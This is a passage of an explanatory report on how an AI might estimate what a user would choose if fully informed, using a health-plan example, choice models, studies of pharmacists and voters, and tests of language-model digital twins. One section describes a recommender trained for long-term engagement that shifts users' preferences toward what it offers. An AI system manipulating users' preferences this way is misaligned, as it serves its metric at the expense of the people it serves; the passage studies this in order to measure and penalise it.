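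In an earlier version, Abaluck and Compiani gave three conditions that together let choices alone reveal shoppers' preferences. The researcher must be able to see the feature that is hidden from shoppers. Anyone who looks closely at one product must also look closely at every product that seemed better at first sight. Shoppers must then pick the best of the products they looked at. Under these conditions, the researcher can examine how the effect of one feature on sales changes as another feature changes. This reveals what people value even when many of them overlook something.

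Abaluck and colleagues successfully forecast the average response to new information in a laboratory experiment where looking further was costly. Applied to data from the travel site Expedia, their method also identified which feature was not immediately visible in the search results. The forecast is some of the best evidence for this approach because the researchers could compare it with what informed people did. But it covered only the average response to a fact that people could have looked up. The method is better suited to a health-plan user who hasn't read the list of hospitals than to one who misjudges her own risk.

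### Ranges instead of a single answer

If the AI doesn't know what users knew, it can still consider which preferences are possible. Suppose that of every 100 users, 20 will go to hospital and 80 buy plan B, and that peace of mind is worth the same amount, c, to all users. Some users may have private information about their health, but the AI doesn't know which ones.

If c were zero, people would buy plan B only if their risk were at least 30%. Even if all 20 future patients bought it, a group with an average risk of at least 30% would contain fewer than 67 people (20/0.3). Since 80 people bought the plan, c can't be zero. The average risk among those 80 is at most 25%, so the savings are worth at most 500 on average and c must be at least 100. It also can't be above 600, because then the 20 people who turned the plan down would have bought it even if they were sure of staying healthy.

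So c lies between 100 and 600. A user who learns that her risk is 20%, and knows nothing else about her health, would keep plan B if c is above 200. The purchases therefore show that people care about more than average cost, but not what they would choose if informed.

Gualdani and Sinha (2023), in *Identification in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. They imagine an all-knowing adviser who recommends an option to each person. A set of preferences is possible if some pattern of recommendations meets three requirements:

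- It fits the true frequency of each situation, such as 20 hospital stays per 100 users.
- People who receive a recommendation do best, on average, by following it.
- The recommendations match the choices that people actually made.

A computer can quickly check whether any candidate preferences meet these conditions, because the conditions are all linear equations and inequalities. It discards the preferences that fail and calculates the informed choices under the rest, which gives a range of possible informed choices. The method can't narrow this range without a further restriction, such as an assumed form for people's preferences or differences in the circumstances in which they chose.

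Gualdani and Sinha used this method to estimate how England would have voted in the 2017 general election with full information. They assumed that voters knew how far they were from each party on prominent issues, such as taxes and the European Union, but might not know about the candidates' qualities or the parties' positions on less publicised issues. They estimated that, with full information, far fewer people would have abstained, the two largest parties, the Conservatives and Labour, would have lost votes, and the Liberal Democrats and Greens would have gained them. They did this without testing anyone's political knowledge. But nobody can check the estimates by rerunning the election with informed voters, and they show how the parties' vote shares would have changed but not which individuals would have changed their minds.

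The ranges can be very wide. In an earlier version (2020) of *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, Gualdani and Sinha set the preferences of simulated people, including a weight of 1.6 on a visible product feature, and then tried to recover that weight from the people's choices.

| Share of people who were fully informed | Estimate if the researcher assumes everyone was | Range without that assumption |
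|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.42 | 0.4 or more |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.5 to 2.7 |
| 100% | 1.60 | 0 to 2.2 |

Wrongly assuming full information more than doubled the estimate in the top row but made the estimate in the hotel example too low. The direction of the error depends on what information people lack. Customers who don't see a fee can't react to it, so they seem not to care about it. The simulated people saw the feature but didn't know how well the product would suit them in other ways, so they gave the feature more weight than they would have if informed.

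Gualdani and Sinha also simulated a choice between insurance plans, and there the method revealed almost nothing about how much people disliked risk. This is discouraging for the health-plan user's case, because the AI most needs to know how much she dislikes risk.

The method also assumes that people's beliefs are right on average, even if individuals know little. Suppose every user thinks her risk is 50% and cares only about cost. All 100 would buy plan B. Their true average risk is 20%, so the method would imply that peace of mind is worth at least 200 to them and that they would keep the plan if informed. In fact, all of them would switch. The ranges allow for ignorance but not for a mistake that most people share, and shared mistakes are a common reason to inform people.

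### Behaviour that an AI has already shaped

Past behaviour also reflects what people were shown. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the sales that people really like the products. If an app has spent three years showing stories about ruinous hospital bills to the health-plan user, her purchases may reflect the app's choice of stories more than her own preferences. The AI would then need to estimate what she would prefer if she had seen something else.

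Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this for systems that recommend content. It starts from a record of what each user saw and chose:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and predicts their current preferences.
2. A choice model, like the one with random error above, turns those preferences into a predicted choice from the next set of items. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices.
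3. To try out a different recommender, the program lets it pick the next items, simulates the user's choice and adds both to the history.
4. It repeats this many times and sees where the preferences end up.

Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is the preferences people would develop if they knew about all the available content and could take it all in. This is close to an informed choice, but no data on such people exist. The researchers instead use a recommender that shows random items, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". Random items remove the recommender's influence, but someone who sees ten random videos isn't well informed about the thousands they didn't see.

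Researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. One recommender was trained to maximise long-term engagement. Its recommendations scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users ended up with, but −1.09 when judged by the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. It had shifted users' preferences towards what it offered. A second recommender, which was penalised for shifting preferences, scored 5.28 and 4.57 respectively.

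The program had to estimate these scores from choices alone. It correctly ranked the second recommender higher by natural preferences, but it estimated the first recommender's score as 2.05 when the true score was −1.09. An AI could therefore have some confidence in the program's estimates when comparing two recommenders, but much less when judging whether users would approve of either one.

The method predicted preferences nearly as well as a calculation based on exactly how the simulated users' preferences changed, even when the researchers gave it a somewhat inaccurate choice model. Inaccurate choice models also tended to predict choices less well, which would help a company notice the problem with real users. But a company can't always detect a wrong model this way, because two models can predict the same choices. The two explanations of the health-plan purchase, for example, differ only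 in what they predict will happen when the user learns something new.

### When the same person chooses differently

We have assumed so far that a user's preferences stay the same unless something changes them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's choices change without new information. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. The main results come from 404 people who each completed three to five sessions of 60 decisions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled.

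When people saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They were less consistent when the choice was hard or when they took more of the patients' features into account, and slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide. This inconsistency limits how accurately any method can predict individual choices. If someone gives their usual answer 85% of the time, even an AI that always predicts that answer will be wrong 15% of the time.

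The researchers then trained AI models to predict each person's decisions. One kind of model, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. In three of the four tests, errors for the least stable group also tended to increase as more decisions passed after training, so these people's old choices predicted their new ones less well within days.

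Some participants began to rely more on the one feature they cared about most. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later choices. Or they may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier choices are better evidence of what they would decide after careful thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, even over several sessions, because choices don't include the person's reasons. The participants were ordinary people making hypothetical decisions, and changes over months or years could be larger.

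An AI that reads a purchase record has the same difficulty. Suppose the health-plan user buys plan B three years in a row and then switches to plan A. If the switch was random error, the AI should still estimate that she prefers plan B. If she has become less worried about large bills, it should give her latest choice the most weight. If she switched because she read that her risk is 20%, her latest purchase is the informed choice the AI was trying to estimate. These explanations lead to different predictions for next year, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask her why she switched.

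## Can the choices of better-informed people stand in for the user's own?

The health-plan user's record contains only choices she made without knowing her risk, so the AI can look at what other people chose between the same plans when they knew theirs. If 70 of 100 well-informed people who resemble her chose plan A, the AI estimates a 70% chance that she would choose it if she knew her risk.

For each person, the AI needs some measured characteristics X, such as age, income and health, and a measure of knowledge K. Its estimate is then

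P(she would choose A if informed) ≈ P(A | X = hers, K = high).

The AI doesn't have to work out which beliefs and preferences led to anyone's choice. Instead it assumes that among people with the same X, knowledge is unrelated to taste:

Y(k) ⊥ K | X,

where k is what the informed people know and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". In other words, if everyone with her age, income and health learned the facts, those who had known them all along and those who had just found out would choose plan A equally often.

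Made-up numbers show what happens when the assumption is false:

| People with the same age, income and health | Choose plan A now | Would choose plan A if informed |
|---|---|---|
| Already informed | 70% | 70% |
| Uninformed | 20% | 45% |

The AI has only the data in the middle column, so it estimates that information would raise the uninformed group's share from 20% to 70%. Information would actually raise it only to 45%. The remaining 25 points come from a difference in taste between the two groups. Perhaps people who study insurance documents enjoy saving money and don't much mind an occasional large bill. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

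### What pharmacists buy for a headache

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 on its website for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for its own aspirin, which had the same active ingredient and dose. Someone who buys Bayer may value the brand or wrongly believe that it works better, much as the health-plan user may value peace of mind or overestimate her risk.

To separate the two explanations, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues compared what experts and other shoppers buy in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2014). They combined the scanned purchases of American households from 2004 to 2011 with surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. Pharmacists could name the active ingredient of a well-known headache remedy 89% of the time, compared with 59% for the average respondent. Pharmacists bought national brands 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper.

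Pharmacists also differ from other shoppers in income, education and where they shop. The researchers therefore compared purchases of products with the same active ingredient, form and strength, made at the same chain, in the same local market and in the same quarter. They also adjusted for income and other demographics. With these controls, households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or doctor were 15 percentage points more likely than other households to buy the store brand.

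Experts' choices could still reflect different tastes. A general liking for bargains seems unlikely to explain why healthcare workers bought more store-brand headache remedies, because they were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda. Chefs bought more of those, at 77% compared with 60% for the average shopper. Staff discounts and free samples are also an unlikely explanation, because the difference in headache remedies remained among healthcare workers who were not currently employed. Among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and thought store brands just as safe, working in healthcare made little difference to which remedies they bought.

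These checks make the assumption believable for headache pills. Bronnenberg and colleagues add that any remaining difference in taste probably makes their estimate too low, since doctors, if anything, care more than other people about the quality of medicine. An AI can't assume the error will run in the same direction elsewhere, because in the insurance example the difference in taste made the estimate too high.

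The comparison also measures more than the effect of a few facts. A pharmacist knows which facts matter and how to use them, so pharmacists' purchases suggest what a shopper would buy with a pharmacist's expertise. A shopper who has just read that two pills contain the same ingredient may choose differently than a pharmacist would. Acting on the estimate could also do harm. If Bayer relieves pain better because the shopper believes in it, through a placebo effect, then a shopper who learns the truth may switch brands and have worse headaches.

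Experts sometimes buy the same things as other people. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying the national brand by only 2% on average. This suggests that, for most groceries, people who pay for the national brand would still want it if they knew more.

### Sugary drinks

Tastes differ much more for cola than for brands of aspirin, so a study of sugary drinks has to measure those tastes. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, surveyed 18,000 American households whose grocery purchase data they had. The survey tested knowledge of nutrition and asked people whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. It also asked how much they liked the taste of various drinks and how important staying healthy was to them.

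The researchers estimated how purchases change with knowledge and self-control among households with similar tastes, incomes and other characteristics. They then predicted what each household would buy if it had perfect self-control and knew as much as the 24 dietitians and nutritionists in the survey, who averaged 0.92 out of 1 on the nutrition test. For knowledge alone, the calculation is

ln(s\*) = ln(s) + τ × (0.92 − b),

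where s is what the household buys now, s\* is what it would buy with a dietitian's knowledge, b is its test score, and τ is the change in ln(s) for each extra point of knowledge. If τ were −0.7, a household that scored 0.60 would buy e^(−0.7 × 0.32) = 0.80 times as much as now, or 20% less.

Allcott and colleagues predicted how much less the average household would consume in sugary drinks if it lacked neither knowledge nor self-control. The reduction was 31% based on scanned purchases and 37% based on what people said they drank. Only part of that reduction is an estimate of informed choice, because someone who drinks more than she thinks she should may already know what sugar does. An AI estimating what she would choose if informed should use the part due to knowledge and treat self-control as a separate question.

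The researchers call the assumption that knowledge is unrelated to any unmeasured taste "the key weakness of our approach". They tested it by leaving out controls. Leaving out age, race, household size and location hardly changed the results, which is mildly reassuring. But leaving out tastes, income and education made knowledge and self-control seem more important. Because surveys measure tastes imperfectly, some of that exaggeration probably remains in the 31%.

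They also point out that the pharmacist study depends on the same assumption, though the assumption looks safer there. If store-brand and national-brand pills were known to be perfect substitutes, nobody would need to study pharmacists to show that paying extra is a mistake. Studying them is useful only if the brands might differ in some way that matters, and pharmacists might care about that difference more or less than other shoppers do.

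### How would a better-informed electorate vote?

Political scientists have used the same method to estimate how people would vote if they knew more about politics. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, describes a version by Scott Althaus:

1. A survey asks people for their political preferences and demographic details, and tests their political knowledge.
2. A statistical model estimates how the chance of holding each preference depends on knowledge and demographics together.
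3. For each person, the researcher raises the knowledge score to the maximum, leaves everything else unchanged, and reads off the new probability.
4. Averaging these probabilities gives the preferences of an informed public.

The model assigns a poor rural voter the estimated preferences of a knowledgeable poor rural voter, which may differ from those of a knowledgeable rich one. It therefore doesn't assume that everyone would agree with the best-informed people. Althaus found that informed preferences differed from reported ones by an average of 12.8 percentage points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. The second figure is smaller because some individual changes cancel out.

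In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels reports similar work on the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. People's votes were about halfway between the votes they would have cast if fully informed and votes decided by coin toss. The popular vote differed from the informed result by an average of three percentage points, mostly because uninformed voters favoured the president or party already in office. Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to 2,194 people in a British survey and estimated that full information would have raised support for remaining in the European Union from 49.4% to 54.5%. He suggests that a democracy could let everyone vote and then use this method to work out the informed result.

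"Fully informed" has a modest meaning in these studies. In the British example, it meant answering six questions correctly. A more demanding definition by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, cited in Althaus's 2003 book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, includes what people would know in retrospect after living with the consequences of each option. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people who can answer such questions usually know a lot else about politics, which is plausible, but they may still not know the facts that matter for a particular decision. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much the government spends on foreign aid, influence people's judgments in ways that measures of general knowledge miss. An AI looking for informed peers should therefore check whether they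 knew their own risk of a hospital stay, rather than rely on their degrees or their scores on a general insurance quiz.

The researcher must also decide which characteristics to hold fixed. If the model includes none, everyone gets the same average effect of information, so the result has little to do with any particular person. Including all of a person's attitudes leaves nothing for information to change. The health-plan user's fear of large bills is a difficult case. If the fear is part of her character, the AI should compare her with informed people who share it. If she is afraid because she thinks a hospital stay is likely, information would reduce the fear, and holding it fixed would hide the effect the AI is trying to estimate.

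### Do informed people differ only in what they know?

People who know a lot about politics usually have more education and more interest in the subject, and both can change a person's values as well as their knowledge. Fowler and Margolis (2014), in *A more informed electorate would benefit the Democratic Party*, give an example from American surveys about capital gains, the profits from selling investments. Among people who knew which party was keener to raise the tax on these profits, 58% wanted it to be at least as high as the tax on ordinary income, compared with 77% of those who didn't know. As Fowler and Margolis say, the two groups probably had different opinions to begin with, so the gap is not good evidence that learning the parties' positions makes people less keen on the tax.

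In two experiments, researchers avoided this problem by choosing at random who would learn the parties' positions. In the first, participants read about six issues, including abortion and the minimum wage. Those who had known least moved towards the Democratic Party by 15% of the scale that measured their attitudes to the parties. The second experiment, with different people and different issues, gave nearly the same result. Bartels, comparing informed and uninformed voters, found instead that a lack of information had slightly helped Democratic candidates. These findings are not directly comparable, because Bartels studied votes in earlier decades, while the experiments measured attitudes after people had learned only where the parties stood. Still, the conflict shows that an AI shouldn't rely on a comparison with informed peers alone, even to predict the direction in which information would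 change a user's choice.

Randomised experiments by Gilens and by Fowler and Margolis show that information changes people's views. Knowledge therefore matters, and the objection is only that comparing people who differ in knowledge is an unreliable way to measure its effect.

Ahlstrom-Vij defends the comparison by arguing, following Althaus, that being informed involves habits of thinking and background knowledge that take more than a few days to acquire, so even a deliberative poll may not produce informed people. He may be right, but years of following politics can also change what a person cares about. If they do, the model estimates how she would vote if she had lived a rather different life. An AI estimating what the health-plan user would choose after hearing one figure has a narrower question to answer, and a randomised experiment on its other users would come closer to answering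 it than the comparison would.

### From 70 in 100 to one person

Suppose the assumption holds and 70% of informed people like the user choose plan A. This gives the AI a probability that she would choose plan A, not her actual preference. If the AI puts everyone like her on plan A, it will be wrong for 30 in 100 of them, and it can't tell whether she is one of the 30.

Uncertainty about what each person would choose matters less in an election. Someone with a 70% chance of voting to remain can count as 0.7 of a vote, and the total will be about right. A user choosing a health plan has to pick one, so the estimate can't be split between plans.

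The same 70% can also describe very different groups. If all 100 people lean slightly towards plan A and would each pick it seven times out of ten, the user probably has no strong preference, and the wrong plan would do her little harm. If instead 70 people firmly want plan A and 30 firmly want plan B, she probably has a definite preference that the AI hasn't found. The AI can tell these cases apart by asking the informed people again a few weeks later. About 58% of the first group would give the same answer both times (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with everyone in the second.

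Matching the user to informed people on more characteristics can improve the estimate. If half of the informed people have savings and 95% of those choose plan A, while only 45% of the others do, knowing whether the user has savings helps a great deal. But each added characteristic leaves fewer people to compare the user with. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 1,024 types, so 10,000 informed people would include only about ten of each type on average. With ten people, an estimate of 70% has a standard error of 14 points. A statistical model can also use data from people of other types, but it has to assume that different types respond to information in similar ways.

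The AI should also consider that the user bought plan B, because people who would want plan B if informed are more likely to have bought it while uninformed. Suppose all 30 of the people who want plan B when informed would also have bought it without the information, as would half of the 70 who want plan A. Then 65 people would have bought plan B, and 35 of them want plan A when informed. The probability that the user would want plan A if informed therefore falls from 70% to 35/65, or 54%, and the AI no longer has much reason to switch her. To make this adjustment, the AI needs to know what the same people chose before and after they learned the facts, which it can't find out by comparing different people.

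The method works best when informed people nearly all agree. Pharmacists who lived alone bought national-brand headache remedies only 5% of the time, though there were just 22 such households. If other shoppers would agree as closely once informed, an AI that buys the store brand will seldom differ from its user's own informed choice. Informed people are unlikely to agree so closely about insurance, because they differ in how much they mind a large bill.

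### What people do when they know someone's informed choice

Even a perfect estimate helps the user only if whoever acts for her follows it. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tested what people do when they can decide for someone else. In the larger of two experiments, 600 participants, mostly students, could either let another person choose between a safe sum of money and a lottery or impose one of the options. The lottery paid slightly more on average but had a 20% chance of paying nothing. The participants knew the odds and gained nothing from the outcome.

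When the other person knew the odds, 8% of participants intervened, compared with 22% when the other person didn't. Participants who intervened without knowing what the person would have chosen if informed tended to impose what they liked themselves. Those who preferred the safe sum were 26 percentage points more likely to impose it, even after Grossmann controlled for what they thought other people would want. Participants' guesses about other people were also biased toward their own preferences. Those who preferred the safe sum estimated that 76% of informed people would choose it, while those who preferred the lottery estimated 60%.

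In another part of the experiment, the other person was again uninformed, but participants learned which option that person would have chosen knowing the odds. This had a clear influence. If the person's informed choice was the safe sum, participants who intervened were about 25 points more likely to impose it. But they didn't simply carry out the informed choice. In Grossmann's model, the value an intervener places on option z is

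W(z) = φ × U(z) + (1 − φ) × V(z),

where U(z) is 1 if the intervener prefers z and 0 otherwise, V(z) is the same for the other person's informed preference, and φ is the weight on the intervener's own preference. Someone who only wanted to carry out the informed choice would have a φ of zero. The estimate was 0.43, with a margin of error of about 0.21. The model also allows for a lot of randomness, and it implies that interveners who disagreed with the person's informed choice would impose it only about 53% of the time.

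People also leaned towards the safe option for reasons other than their own preference. When the intervener and the other person both preferred the safe sum, interveners imposed it in 43 of 54 cases (80%). When both preferred the lottery, they imposed it in only 12 of 23 (52%). The numbers are small, but Grossmann plausibly suggests that people don't want to feel responsible for someone else's loss. A company that runs an AI could have a similar motive. Users who are switched to plan A and then get a bill for 2,000 will complain, while users who pay too much for plan B may never notice. The company might therefore set the AI to choose plan B even when the AI's estimate favours plan A.

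Most participants were happy to let the other person decide with better information. When they could reveal the odds, about 80% did.

Grossmann's design also suggests a way to learn one person's informed choice without relying on peers. The other person chose between the safe sum and the lottery for several possible odds, without knowing which were the real ones. An AI could likewise ask the health-plan user which plan she would want if her chance of a hospital stay were 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and then use her answer for 20%. That answer would be her own, not an inference from what 70 out of 100 strangers chose. But this works only when she can easily imagine the missing fact being different, and she may answer a hypothetical question less carefully than a real one.

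## How well can a language model predict the choices of one person?

An AI could also give a language model everything it knows about the health-plan user and have the model answer as she would. Researchers call this kind of simulation a digital twin. The AI can question the twin without tiring or annoying the user, and can tell it that the risk of a hospital stay is 20% without affecting her.

This helps only if the twin already resembles her. The AI should therefore first test the twin on choices she makes with the information she already has, because it can check those. If the twin picks plan A where she bought plan B, its choice after hearing the 20% figure is poor evidence about hers. Even a correct prediction would not show that the twin would choose as she would if informed, because users who buy plan B for different reasons may choose differently once they know the risk. Separate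 tests are needed to find out whether twins change their minds as people do.

### Building a twin

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A person provides data about themselves, such as an interview, a long survey or a record of their behaviour.
2. Researchers hold back some of the person's answers, or ask new questions later.
3. A language model reads the rest of the data in its prompt and answers the held-out questions as that person.
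4. The researchers compare the model's answers with the real ones.

Some researchers first train the model on other people's data and answers, so that it can learn how the two are related.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, on subjects from their childhood to their experiences of arrest, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words. Participants then completed the General Social Survey (which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family), a personality questionnaire, and five economic games with real money at stake. They answered again two weeks later.

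The held-out questions must not be too similar to the data the model is given. If someone mentions in the interview that she goes to church every week, a question about church attendance tests only whether the model can find that sentence. Park and colleagues therefore removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview or with other survey questions.

### Three scores for the same twin

Suppose 100 users say whether they would buy plan B, and 80 say yes. Two weeks later, 90% give the same answer, so their test-retest consistency is 90%. The table compares a twin system that answers yes for everyone with one that distinguishes somewhat between users.

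| | Always answers yes | Distinguishes between users |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the 80 who say yes | 80 | 70 |
| Correct for the 20 who say no | 0 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy divided by test-retest consistency | 89% | 89% |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0.38 |

Dividing by consistency is reasonable, because nobody should expect a twin to match a person's answers much better than her own repeated answers match each other. But it makes the typical answer look impressive. A company could truthfully advertise that its twins are 89% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, even though the system in the middle column uses no information about any individual.

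Correlation across people exposes this. It measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also give higher answers, and it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. (It is strictly undefined when every twin gives the same answer, and researchers usually count that as 0.) If r is the correlation, the best straight-line prediction from the twins' answers has a typical error of

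√(1 − r²)

times the error from predicting the average for everybody. A correlation of 0.2 therefore reduces the error by only 2%, while a correlation of 0.6 reduces it by 20%.

Researchers sometimes calculate the correlation across questions for one person instead, and a high correlation is much easier to reach this way. Nearly everybody gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others, so a twin that gives only the typical answer to each question will still score well.

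Correlation across people doesn't detect errors that shift every answer by the same amount. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each off by one point, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair gets the difference between the two people right. An AI could correct the second pair by comparing some twins with real users and subtracting a point from each answer. This kind of correction can't recover the differences between people when all the twins give the same answer.

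### What a two-hour interview adds

In the current version of the paper, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 for the prompted twins. People were 79.5% consistent with their own answers on the General Social Survey.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
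| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and survey, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |

Guessing the most common answer, which ignores the person entirely, already scores 75% in the right-hand column, so 87% is less impressive than it sounds. Measured from that baseline, the interview took the twins halfway to people's own consistency, and adding the survey took them two-thirds of the way, so their predictions do reflect real information about individuals. On questions with ordered answers, the twins with both kinds of data had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants, compared with 0.76 between the participants' own two sets of answers.

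An earlier version of this work became well known for its 85% figure. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* explains that this is the twins' accuracy relative to people's own consistency. That version used GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. The interview twins have gone from 85% to about 87% with a far more capable model, though the comparison is rough because the questions may have changed.

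Training made a clearer difference. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, was 69.0% accurate when it only read the interview and survey, and 75.2% accurate after training on other participants' data and their answers to the same questions. A company could try the same with informed choices by informing some of its users and training a model on what they chose.

The economic games are closer to the health-plan user's decision, because participants had money at stake. In these games, twins with the interview and survey had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographic facts and 0.21 for people repeating their own choices. So twins given participants' life stories predicted their opinions well, but they were no better than twins with only demographic facts at predicting how participants would divide money or whether they would cooperate.

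### The same people, new questions

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, finances and reasoning. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original digital twins, which used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate these people, predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy. That is about 88% of people's consistency with their own answers when asked again.

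Peng and colleagues invited people from this dataset back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as their willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They registered the outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick favorable ones afterwards. The main twins used GPT-4.1. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so even random answers score well.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
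|---|---|---|
| The person's full survey history | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers raised its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over giving it no information about them. The correlation improved more, to 0.197, but that is too low to be much use for one person. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had a correlation of 0.232.

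The paper describes five distortions in the twins' answers. The most basic, "insufficient individuation", is that the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the model's answer without any personal data, but 0.252 away from the real person's answer. The second distortion is stereotyping. The answers of twins with the full history were only 0.132 away from those of twins with the 14 demographic facts.

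Peng and colleagues also found representation bias, meaning that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The twins had ideological biases too, such as being more accepting than their human counterparts of employers using algorithms to hire people, and more inclined to think that people can be trusted. An AI that relied on such twins would serve some users worse than others, and its estimates would be skewed towards the model's biases.

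The last distortion, hyper-rationality, is a particular problem for estimates of informed choice. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the real people did not. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) includes an example from the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, in which people estimate the number of African countries after seeing another number that tends to influence them. Twins based on three different models gave the correct answer, 54, between 93% and almost 100% of the time. In a vaccine scenario, 0.2% to 9.4% of twins refused the vaccine, depending on the model, compared with roughly 45% of people in typical studies.

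A twin of the health-plan user could make the same kind of error. She thinks her chance of a hospital stay is 50%, but the model may assume a figure closer to the true one and pick plan A. That answer would be wrong about what she chooses now. It also might not be her informed choice, because it may reflect the model's own view of a sensible purchase rather than how she would weigh the facts.

The problem persists in newer models. Zhang and Ma repeated the Twin-2K-500 tests with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and found accuracies from 67.8% to 72.0%. Most correlations across people were below 0.3, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions were medium to large, as expected if the twins mostly reproduce typical answers. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known human biases on average, compared with five to seven for the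 other models, but it was slightly less accurate about individuals than two older DeepSeek models.

### Why do some twins do much better?

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, tested digital twins built from data collected for other purposes. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, because it resembles the mixed records that companies keep about customers. Three open models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) used up to 766 answers from each of 500 people to predict their answers to 183 other questions.

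Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.59. Without the personal data, Qwen 3's accuracy fell only to about 65%, but its correlation fell to zero. Adding more data raised the correlation much more than it raised accuracy, and most of the benefit came from the first three-quarters of the available questions.

A correlation of 0.59 is three times what Peng and colleagues found, most likely because of the questions asked. Only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most concerned circumstances such as work, housing, income and migration, which people's other circumstances often reveal. Someone's income and family size are good clues to the kind of home they live in, but not to how much a large bill would upset them. The study is good evidence that a language model can fill in gaps in a customer's file, but much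 weaker evidence that it can predict what the customer wants.

Records of behaviour can be even less informative. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social-media posts and had the models complete a 60-question personality test as if they were those people. Models given posts did not consistently make better predictions than a model given none, and longer selections of posts did not reliably help. The models did best for people with average personalities. For people at the extremes, the predictions often stayed close to the middle or were good at only one end of the scale.

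The models in that study, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, are old, so newer ones may extract more from the same posts. But the same problem could affect the health-plan user. A twin may predict her well without knowing anything about her if she minds large bills about as much as most people. A personal estimate would help her most if she minds them much more than most people do, but that is also when she is least likely to get one.

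### Could twins replace asking people?

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if twins carry real information about individuals, a study should need fewer human participants, because the twins' answers could make up for some of the missing ones. They tested this on 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. In each experiment, people saw one of two versions of a question.

A twin can reproduce the average difference between versions of an experiment without using any information about individuals. Wang and colleagues therefore compared only people who had seen the same version, and checked whether the twins could predict who among them would give higher answers. The median correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.028. In one experiment, which described the same choice in terms of gains or losses, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins'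 answers by 0.94, but the correlation between individual people and their twins was 0.003.

The saving in participants depends on the square of the correlation. With unlimited twins, their answers can reduce the variance of a study's estimate by at most r². A study that recruits 90% of its intended participants therefore needs

r² > 1 − 0.9 = 0.1,

or a correlation above about 0.32, to recover the lost precision. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, so the twins could not replace even a tenth of the participants. Some of these questions may get such inconsistent answers that nobody could predict them, in which case the twins deserve only part of the blame.

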